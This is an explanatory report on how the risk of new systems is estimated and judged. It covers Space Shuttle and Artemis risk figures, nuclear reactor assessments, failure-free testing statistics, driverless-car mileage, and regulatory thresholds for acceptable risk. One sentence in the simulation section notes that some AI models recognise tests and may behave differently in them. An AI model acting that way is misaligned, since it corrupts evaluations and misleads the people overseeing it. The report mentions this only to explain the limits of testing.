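Estimates of the shuttle's early risk differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and later accounts do not always agree on who believed what. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, compared the views of managers and engineers in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. In 2017, Bill Gerstenmaier, who led NASA's human spaceflight programmes from 2005 to 2019, described the calculations for the shuttle's first flight. Spaceflight Now's *Lunar demo mission to provide ‘stress test’ for NASA’s Artemis moon program* quotes his description. Newswav's *Is Artemis 2 Too Risky for Astronauts?* gives another figure, credited to NASA's inspector general.

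| Who made the estimate | Period | Risk per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | Up to Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| Working engineers | Up to Challenger | About 1 in 100 | Feynman |
| Engineers assessing the first flight | 1981 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 | Gerstenmaier, in Spaceflight Now |
| Shuttle managers | Early in the programme | 1 in 100 | Newswav |

The two figures for managers are hard to reconcile. Feynman's is better supported, because he wrote soon after the accident and had interviewed some of the people involved, whereas the 1 in 100 figure comes from a second-hand account 40 years later. Managers may also have differed in their estimates. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would mean only one loss in about 300 years of daily launches.

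He found similar disagreement about the shuttle's main engines. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or 500 missions of 500 seconds each. That put the chance of failure from surprises alone at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before he added the problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

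Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had also worked out a base rate for solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's boosters, one of which destroyed Challenger. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 such rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials objected that those rockets had not carried people. NASA argued in a February 1985 document that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman accepted that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two boosters, so even 1 in 100 per booster meant about 1 in 50 per flight.

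### What NASA concluded in hindsight

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used its latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, including both fatal accidents, to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. For each of a series of milestone flights, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, adjusted the model to match the shuttle's design at the time and recalculated the risk of losing the crew and vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues report that the result for the first flight was 1 in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, summarises a newspaper account of NASA's study that gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. The small difference may reflect different versions of the model.

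With a risk of 1 in 9 per flight, and later 1 in 10, NASA should have expected two or three losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, which could easily have been luck, since those odds give about a 25% chance of one loss or none. But a risk of 1 in 100 fits the record about as well, with a 22% chance of at least one loss. Only the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is clearly incompatible with the record, since it gives a 1 in 4,000 chance of any loss by then. The case for a risk near 1 in 10 therefore depends more on what engineers later learned about the boosters' seals, the foam and other hazards than on the number of accidents.

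Benjamin and colleagues also asked what a thorough assessment could have found before the accidents. To approximate what analysts would have believed if neither accident had occurred, they replaced the hindsight model's early values for debris strikes and booster failure with modern ones. The actual risk just before Challenger's last flight came out about five times as high as the risk in this altered model. If the actual risk was 1 in 10, even a careful assessment in 1986 would have given about 1 in 50.

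John Shannon, the shuttle programme manager in 2011, told the newspaper that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. This is fair for the exact figure but less so for its rough size, because Ullian's base rate was available before the accident and hot gas had already damaged booster seals on several flights. In one case it had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because an experiment had shown that a seal could withstand a cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of danger.

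### Risk fell in steps

Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed the main causes of that risk. The large improvements came after accidents, when the causes were obvious. According to Benjamin and colleagues, changes after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk then fell further, but in 1998 it rose by about 80% after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the shuttle. Changes after the Columbia accident in 2003 cut it by about 35%. By the end of the programme, the risk was about 1 in 90.

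A smooth reliability growth curve can hide this pattern. Benjamin and colleagues fitted such curves to the shuttle and three families of rockets, and found that the risk typically halved in about 40 flights. That may be a fair average over a long programme, but the shuttle had seen no such improvement when Challenger launched on the 25th flight. Each earlier success gave outside observers some reason to lower their risk estimates, even though the seals were no safer.

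### The estimate for Artemis I

Spaceflight Now reported that NASA put the risk of losing the Orion capsule on the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 at 1 in 125. The figure came from a probabilistic risk assessment that covered known ways for components to fail, the protection backup systems provide, and shared causes of failure. Launch accounted for 1 in 260, and re-entry and landing for 1 in 890, which leaves about 1 in 330 for the weeks between. The main contributors were strikes by space debris and tiny meteoroids, the rocket's electronics and software, and Orion's propulsion system.

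Cross and Vesely give a base rate of 1 in 10 for the early flights of new rockets from experienced developers, but that counts failed missions rather than lost capsules. The closer comparison is with NASA's estimate of a 1 in 314 chance of losing Orion to a failure of the rocket itself. In the survey by Go and colleagues, about 60% of launch vehicle errors kept the payload from reaching orbit. If the same share of failures would have destroyed Orion, whose escape system was not active on this flight, the base rate implies a risk of about 1 in 17, nearly 19 times NASA's figure. Some credit is due because the rocket's engines and boosters came from the shuttle programme, but even the full ten flights of credit would bring Cross and Vesely's example rocket only to 1 in 75.

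Artemis I succeeded, which does little to show whose estimate was better. Imagine someone who thought it equally likely that the true risk of losing Orion was 1 in 125 or 1 in 10. The flight had a 99.2% chance of success in the first case and 90% in the second. After the flight, the probability that the lower figure is right is:

0.992 / (0.992 + 0.900) ≈ 0.52

It has risen from 50% to 52%. A second success at the same risk would raise it to 55%, and reaching 95% would take about 30 successes in a row.

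The condition of the Orion capsule and its launch site was more informative than a count of successes and failures, which would show only that Orion came back. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) describes more than 100 places where the heat shield had worn away differently than expected. Bolts between the capsule and its service module had partly melted, and radiation had disrupted the electrical power system 24 times. Repairs to the launch platform cost more than $26 million, about five times the budget.

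NASA investigated these problems and delayed the next flight, which the shuttle managers had not done with the seals. The inspector general warned that the remedies could have side effects, so engineers had to understand how each change affected the rest of the system. Artemis II returned safely on 10 April 2026, and NASA (2026) reported that its heat shield had lost much less material, in fewer and smaller pieces. That is good evidence that the heat shield problem is under control, but much weaker evidence about the total risk.

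### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors offer a test outside spaceflight. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first modern full-scale probabilistic risk assessment, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for American plants. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. Benjamin and colleagues counted three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 5,000, which is four times the predicted rate. The first two occurred within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate.

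The causes also fit the pattern. The control room at Three Mile Island lacked adequate instruments for diagnosing the problem, and the study had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk analyses of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk, and they acknowledge that others would disagree.

This evidence is weaker than the shuttle's, though. If the prediction had been right, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. But the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design. Without Chernobyl there were two accidents, and two or more would occur about 17% of the time if the prediction were right. The count also ends around 2014. With more than 400 reactors running worldwide, the years since have added roughly 5,000 reactor-years without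 another core melt, which lowers the observed rate for all three accidents to about three times the prediction. Counting damaged reactors instead of accidents would raise the rate again, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima.

### Adding a margin for unknown risks

Benjamin and colleagues, whose work NASA funded, propose adding a margin for risks that are unknown or underappreciated. They express it as a ratio, m, to the known risk:

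total risk = known risk × (1 + m)

They chose the ratios mainly by comparing the early and later records of the shuttle and several rockets. Early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, built in a great hurry, had about ten times their known risk, and the American Atlas had about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no excess risk because it was developed from the Thor, whose failures in five of its first ten launches revealed many of the design's faults before Delta flew. The last column below applies each ratio to the Artemis I estimate as an illustration.

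| Margin ratio | Kind of programme | Main evidence | 1 in 125 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Several launchers after 125 flights | 1 in 125 |
| About 1 | New system with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Delta, first 75 flights | 1 in 63 |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, with cost and schedule at least equal to safety; or new technology under heavy time pressure, but with safety first | Atlas, first 75 flights | 1 in 42 |
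| About 4 | New technology and heavy time pressure, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle, first 75 flights | 1 in 25 |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, and technology far beyond the builder's experience | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights | 1 in 13 |

The margin also lowers the total known risk a builder can accept. If the limit is 1 in 100 and the ratio is 4, the known risks can total no more than 1 in 500, because the other four-fifths of the allowance is for risks that nobody has identified or properly understood.

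Setting the margin for unknown risks in proportion to known risks makes sense if reducing the known risks also reduces the unknown ones, as it often does. After the Columbia accident, NASA began to photograph the shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same inspections could find damage from meteoroids. A fix aimed narrowly at one known fault would not have this wider benefit, so a builder that made only such fixes should not be able to shrink its margin in proportion.

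The method has other weaknesses. Leaving a known scenario out of the assessment lowers both the total and the margin, so the final estimate falls by more than the omitted risk. A ratio also can't correct an estimate that is absurdly low. Multiplying the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still far below 1 in 10. The choice of ratio also depends on whether managers put safety ahead of cost and schedule, and few would admit that they don't, so someone outside the programme should choose it. Cross and Vesely's weighted average avoids some of these problems by drawing on other rockets' failures, but it requires a judgment about flight credit.

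### What these analyses are good for

Engineers who defend probabilistic risk assessment value it largely as a way to compare risks. NASA had earlier relied on lists of hazards without overall probabilities. Hamlin and colleagues explain that this made it hard to rank the shuttle's dangers and impossible to add them up. Their 2009 assessment ranked strikes by meteoroids and orbital debris first, at 31% of the total risk, followed by main engine failure at 13% and debris shed during ascent at 10%. The top ten scenarios made up about 74% of the total. A manager with money for one improvement can use that ranking even if every figure is too low by the same factor.

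The model also indicated when the crew might still be saved. In the 2006 version, almost 90% of the risk began during ascent or in orbit, but more than two-thirds would kill the crew only during entry, which left time to find and repair damage. By 2009, after NASA had reduced foam loss and introduced inspection, repair and rescue, the estimated risk from ascent debris had fallen by about 70%, from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues attributed half of this reduction to the foam changes and half to the new measures in orbit. They estimated that about 40% of the remaining risk involved problems that a crew might still deal with before entry.

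Their total of 1 in 85 was also close to the shuttle's record of two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is a reasonable check on a model of a mature shuttle, but it doesn't show that the method could have predicted the first flight's risk, because the analysts already knew about both accidents.

A ranking of scenarios, like the total, leaves out any scenario that analysts did not list. The method is most dependable for narrow questions about faults that engineers already know. In 2024 a toilet on the International Space Station failed to start because of a manufacturing defect in a capacitor. Brehm and Sturgis examined what the same defect could do to the motor controllers in Orion's life-support system on Artemis II in *Risk Assessment of a Known Capacitor Defect*. Engineers knew the part, the defect and one way it had failed, which is far more than they know about most of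 what can go wrong on a first flight.

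## What failure-free testing can show when there is no track record

Testing can expose faults that nobody thought to put in a fault tree, such as a valve that sticks for a reason the analysts never imagined. The best result a builder can hope for before first use is a long run of trials without a failure, but that proves less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability, p, on every trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit:

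(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To support a claim that a system fails no more than 1% of the time, a builder needs about 300 failure-free trials (299 by the exact formula). Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures in airliner systems, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

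Good systems can also fail the test. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials is ten times better than a 1% limit requires, but has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the builder would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

The 95% means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. Suppose that 90 of 100 devices fail on average once in 90 uses and the other ten almost never fail. About three of the 90 bad devices would pass 300 trials, along with all ten good ones. Nearly a quarter of the devices that pass would therefore be worse than the 1% limit, because most of the devices were bad to begin with.

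### Priors that assume ignorance

Calculating the probability that the next trial will fail requires a prior. When analysts have no useful reference class, they often choose a prior meant to express ignorance. The uniform prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n successes and no failures, it gives a failure probability of 1/(n + 2) for the next trial. The Jeffreys prior, which the FAA used to compare groups of rockets, gives 0.5/(n + 1).

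| Successes, with no failures | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.05 percentage points |

The choice of prior could decide whether a rocket meets a 5% limit after ten successes, but after 1,000 the difference is too small to affect most decisions. However, as long as nothing fails, the uniform prior gives nearly twice the Jeffreys figure no matter how many trials there are, so the choice still matters when the limit is tiny.

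Both priors start with a 50% chance of failure, so neither is neutral. A 50% chance is far too high for a new airliner and too low for a first rocket from a company that has never reached orbit.

A similar calculation applies to systems that run continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if an observer starts with no knowledge of a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t). This chance is 50% when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds to a billion more.

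### Why testing cannot reach the most demanding targets

Also in 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives it a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

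They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to find and fix bugs, and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug was fixed to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the programmers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, so those that remain cause failures rarely and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing lengthened the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

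The other shortcut was redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For more reliable programs, even long testing may not show whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli described versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. A laboratory could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

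Faster computers have weakened part of this argument, because a laboratory can now run many copies of a program on simulated inputs, much faster than real time. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had made much larger tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt then moves to the simulator and to the method for judging whether each answer is right. The strongest claim that can be supported depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that no software can ever support a claim better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

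### Evidence from the design

The main reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Aircraft software goes through years of review, analysis and documentation under the DO-178C guideline, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and 26 for the least critical it covers. This work is meant to find mistakes and does not measure a failure rate, so it is not obvious why more of it should justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

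Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed an answer. Software with no dangerous faults never fails dangerously, however long it runs, and good design evidence raises the probability that a program is of this kind. If that probability is f, and a faulty program fails with probability q on each flight, then:

P(no failure in n flights) = f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^n

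The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first does not. A program with a 99% chance of being fault-free has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the entire life of the fleet.

This belief also lets the same test results support much stronger predictions. Suppose a program has a 90% chance of being fault-free and completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. In the worst case, any fault it has would have about an even chance of escaping those tests. Even then, the program has at least a 97% chance of surviving another 1,000 flights, compared with 50% for an observer who starts from ignorance. At the same level of confidence, the tests could justify flying a small fleet for a few months, though not 100 million flights. Experience with the small fleet would then support a larger one.

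The result depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini had already considered the argument that a program is trustworthy because its developer's method has always worked before. If we start from a uniform prior, ten successes in ten projects still leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next project falls short. In 2011 they complained that the industry still did not collect the data needed for a better estimate, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

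Aviation's own safety record is the best evidence for the reply. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) cites in favor of the existing certification process the fact that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. That record looks less reassuring since two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software was following a dangerous specification. Rushby had warned that most software errors come from wrong requirements, which cannot be found by checking a program against those requirements.

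Even so, the operating record alone could not have justified the one-in-a-billion claim. Rushby estimated in *Explaining Certification* that, without some prior belief about the design, 100 million hours of flying by the Airbus A320 family would support a claim no stronger than about one catastrophic failure per 100 million hours.

Engineers can also avoid relying on such an extreme claim about any one program. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants, as Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. This limit pushes designers towards separate backups. A backup can help even when nobody can show that it fails independently of the main system, as Rushby describes in *Verification & Assurance*. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and a much simpler backup has a 1% chance of containing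 any fault, the two together fail at most once in a million demands. Engineers have a far better chance of establishing that 1% for a small program than for a large one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most assessors cannot honestly specify a full prior distribution. An engineer may be able to defend the statement "I am 90% confident that this system meets its design goal" but have no opinion about how the other 10% is spread. Choosing a convenient curve, such as the uniform prior, adds beliefs that the assessor does not hold, and those beliefs can determine the answer when testing produces no failures.

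Conservative Bayesian inference takes only the limited statement. It considers every prior consistent with that statement, updates each one with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out the result for an assessor who has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal, ε, and wants to claim that it is below some less demanding limit, p. After n trials without a failure:

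P(rate is below p) ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The worst prior has two points. It puts all the confidence exactly at the goal, so the system is no better than the assessor has said, and all the doubt just above the limit, where a bad system is most likely to pass the tests.

The paper's main example is a driverless car. In 2013 Americans suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and the developer wants to claim 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe. Its design goal is 100 times better, and it is 90% confident of having met it. After 69 million miles without a death, a car that meets the goal exactly would have had a 99% chance of such a record, and a car just worse than human drivers would have had a 47% chance:

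(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95

The driving has raised the developer's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of the case still depends on the design evidence. If the developer had started with 10% confidence, it would have needed 476 million miles to reach 95%. The rule of three, which does not use prior belief, gives 275 million.

The method requires much more testing after a failure. To support a limit of one death per 243 million miles after one death has occurred, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 1.15 billion miles, while the developer who is 90% confident of meeting the goal needs 3.9 billion. That developer might believe that the cars are almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible if that were true, so it counts heavily against the belief. The assessor can reduce this effect only by justifying a more detailed prior. According to *Conservative Software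 Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the stated beliefs become more complete.

With this method, failure-free miles can never support a claim that the failure rate is below the design goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates below it. The worst prior also depends on what is being estimated. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for the average failure rate to calculate confidence in a limit on the failure rate gives an answer that is too optimistic.

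### What driverless cars have shown

The 275 million miles come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. It concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 years to cover that distance, without causing a death. The same approach gives much shorter distances for less serious crashes because they happen more often. The injury-crash rates below are for human drivers in the cities where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, operates, and the death rate is national.

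| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

A developer could therefore learn a lot about ordinary injury crashes during testing, but very little about deaths. Inferring the rate of deaths from the rate of injuries assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as human drivers, which is hard to justify because they make different mistakes.

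The objection that RAND's fleet was too small does not change its conclusion about testing before release. A calculation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, assumes 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, 250 days a year. They would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But cars on public roads can kill people, so driving 100,000 of them is already first use on a very large scale. The calculation shows how quickly a developer could learn after release.

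By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. These differences are much too large to be due to chance.

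Waymo's figures do not settle the question RAND asked. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, and Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. The comparison also covers only city streets in places with little snow, and the cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller benefit. The study covered about 50 million miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin the cars had a higher rate than human drivers.

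Almost none of this evidence could have existed before launch. By August 2020, shortly before Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public, it had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads, mostly with a person ready to take over. Even if all those miles had been driverless and free of deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Waymo approves each version of its software based on a safety case, a structured argument from design and test evidence, and does not claim that mileage justifies its releases. It uses the crash record to check afterwards whether that process worked.

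### When tests differ from real use

In all these formulas, n is the number of trials that are independent, resemble real use, and would reveal a failure if one occurred. If n tests don't meet all three conditions, they are equivalent to fewer than n trials, sometimes far fewer.

The most damaging gap is a condition that the tests leave out. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 clean trials in daylight, but a tenth of its real work is at night. The rule of three limits its daytime failure rate to 0.1%. None of the trials took place at night, when the robot might fail every time, so its overall failure rate could be as high as about 10%. Another million daylight trials would barely change that limit, but 300 clean trials at night would lower it to about 0.2%. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody had a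 good way of converting results from one to the other.

Repeating tests also inflates n. If engineers run 30 scenarios ten times each and the system responds much the same way every time, they have closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to test results that may depend on one another in this way.

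Updates cause a similar problem, since most of a developer's test miles are usually on software it has since replaced. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the developer releases a new version after driving its 69 million clean miles. If it is certain that the new version is no more dangerous, all the old miles still count. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million clean miles to make the same claim, and if it is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The 170 million exceeds what the first version needed because the developer had strong design evidence for that version and has only a comparison for the new one. Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many software releases, so they are better evidence about the company's methods than about the version on the road today.

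Tests do not always record failures properly. A safety monitor in a driverless car can brake when it should not or fail to brake when it should, and the second error is usually far more dangerous. Braking also changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car needed to brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that count errors without recording which kind they were, and finds that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

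Simulation is especially vulnerable to these problems because it makes n so large. By August 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles. If those had been real miles without a death, they would have supported a death rate about 36 times lower than that of human drivers. But if there is a 1% chance that a simulator cannot reproduce some fault that would make the system fail once in 100 uses, the estimated failure probability cannot fall below about 1 in 10,000, however many clean runs the simulator produces. Some AI models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In either case, a few hundred trials in realistic conditions can provide more evidence than another billion in the simulator.

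## How acceptable levels of risk are set

Even if realistic trials show that a new system fails less than 1% of the time, someone still has to decide whether that is safe enough. Regulators usually start from risks that people already live with, or from the cost of reducing the new risk, and different starting points can give very different limits.

### Risks people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from how people behave. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure from activities such as hunting, driving, flying and using electricity, and compared them with each activity's value to the people who took part. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great when they choose an activity as when others impose it on them. He also concluded that the risk they accept rises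 roughly with the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

Current limits have a similar gap between risks people choose and risks imposed on them. NASA's 1 in 30 threshold for the crew of an Artemis landing is more than 30,000 times the FAA's limit for any one bystander at a commercial launch.

Starr's method assumes that people accept the risks they live with, but someone who drives an unsafe car may not know the risk or may be unable to afford a better car. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested the assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking 76 people in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies. The participants considered most of them too dangerous as they were, and saw little relation between the activities' risks and their benefits. But they agreed with Starr that voluntary or especially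 beneficial activities could reasonably carry more risk. A weakness of questionnaires is that respondents don't have to pay for the extra safety they ask for.

Neither approach gives one figure for all deaths, because people fear some causes of death much more than others, as the British report *Valuation of health and safety benefits* points out. Who dies also matters. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, off southern England. Britain then introduced licensing for companies that run such activities, even though the record showed a low risk of death. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, discusses the case in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. HSE concluded that the public expects a very high standard of care from organisations that look after young people.

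### No worse than the existing system

A simple standard is that a new system should be no more dangerous than the one it replaces. Driverless cars, for example, could go into service once they killed no more people per mile than human drivers. This standard is easy to explain, and it avoids most arguments about benefits because both systems do the same job. But it also accepts the old system's level of risk, even when that is high. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and cars that only matched human drivers would not lower that number.

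One of the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, set in 1986 is that nuclear power's risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways of generating electricity, according to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025. The NRC's advisers had tried to quantify this comparison in 1980, citing estimates that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it generates. For a nuclear plant with the same output, they proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. The ceiling matched the lowest estimate for coal, and using the highest would have made it 20 times higher. A comparison with wind or solar power instead of coal would be much harder to pass.

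Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours also began with the existing record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

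1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, and the result applies separately to each type of failure, such as the loss of all flight controls.

### A small addition to everyday risk

A system with no predecessor needs a different comparison. One option is to require that it add very little to the risks people face anyway. The NRC's figure is 0.1%. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of dying in other accidents. A similar objective covers cancer deaths within ten miles. If 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, which is roughly the figure the NRC has used, the first objective works out at:

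0.001 × 1/2,000 = 1 in 2 million a year

The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety applied similar reasoning to rocket launches. It recommended that their total yearly risk to the public be a third of the risk that conventional aviation poses to people on the ground.

Few people would notice a 0.1% increase in their risk, but the limit covers only one source of danger, and a thousand such sources would double a person's risk. A percentage limit can also give odd results when the background risk changes. The American accidental death rate roughly doubled between the early 1990s and the early 2020s, largely because of drug overdoses and falls. A limit recalculated from that rate would have doubled too, even though the increase had nothing to do with reactors.

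### Comparing costs with lives saved

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of making a system safer with the value of the harm prevented. In 2001 HSE used a benchmark of about £1 million for each death prevented. The benchmark applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people, and HSE stresses that it is not the value society or a court would put on a particular person's life. The NRC's advisers had suggested $1 million for each delayed cancer death prevented and $5 million for each early death.

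This approach directs money to where it saves the most lives, but it sets no upper limit on risk. If safety costs enough and the product is valuable enough, a system can pass the calculation even though it will probably kill some of the people who work on it.

Weighing safety against cost also depends on values that people dispute. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial figure of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation avoided, a unit that adds up the doses of everyone exposed. The final policy of 1986 omitted the figure, after the commission's advisers had warned that cost-benefit analysis might come to dominate safety decisions. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles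 and ozone, saying that earlier figures had given false precision. The agency still has to weigh health against cost when it decides how much pollution to allow, but outsiders can no longer see what value it puts on health.

A regulator can require the best available technology instead of doing these calculations. HSE points out that applying this rule everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory.

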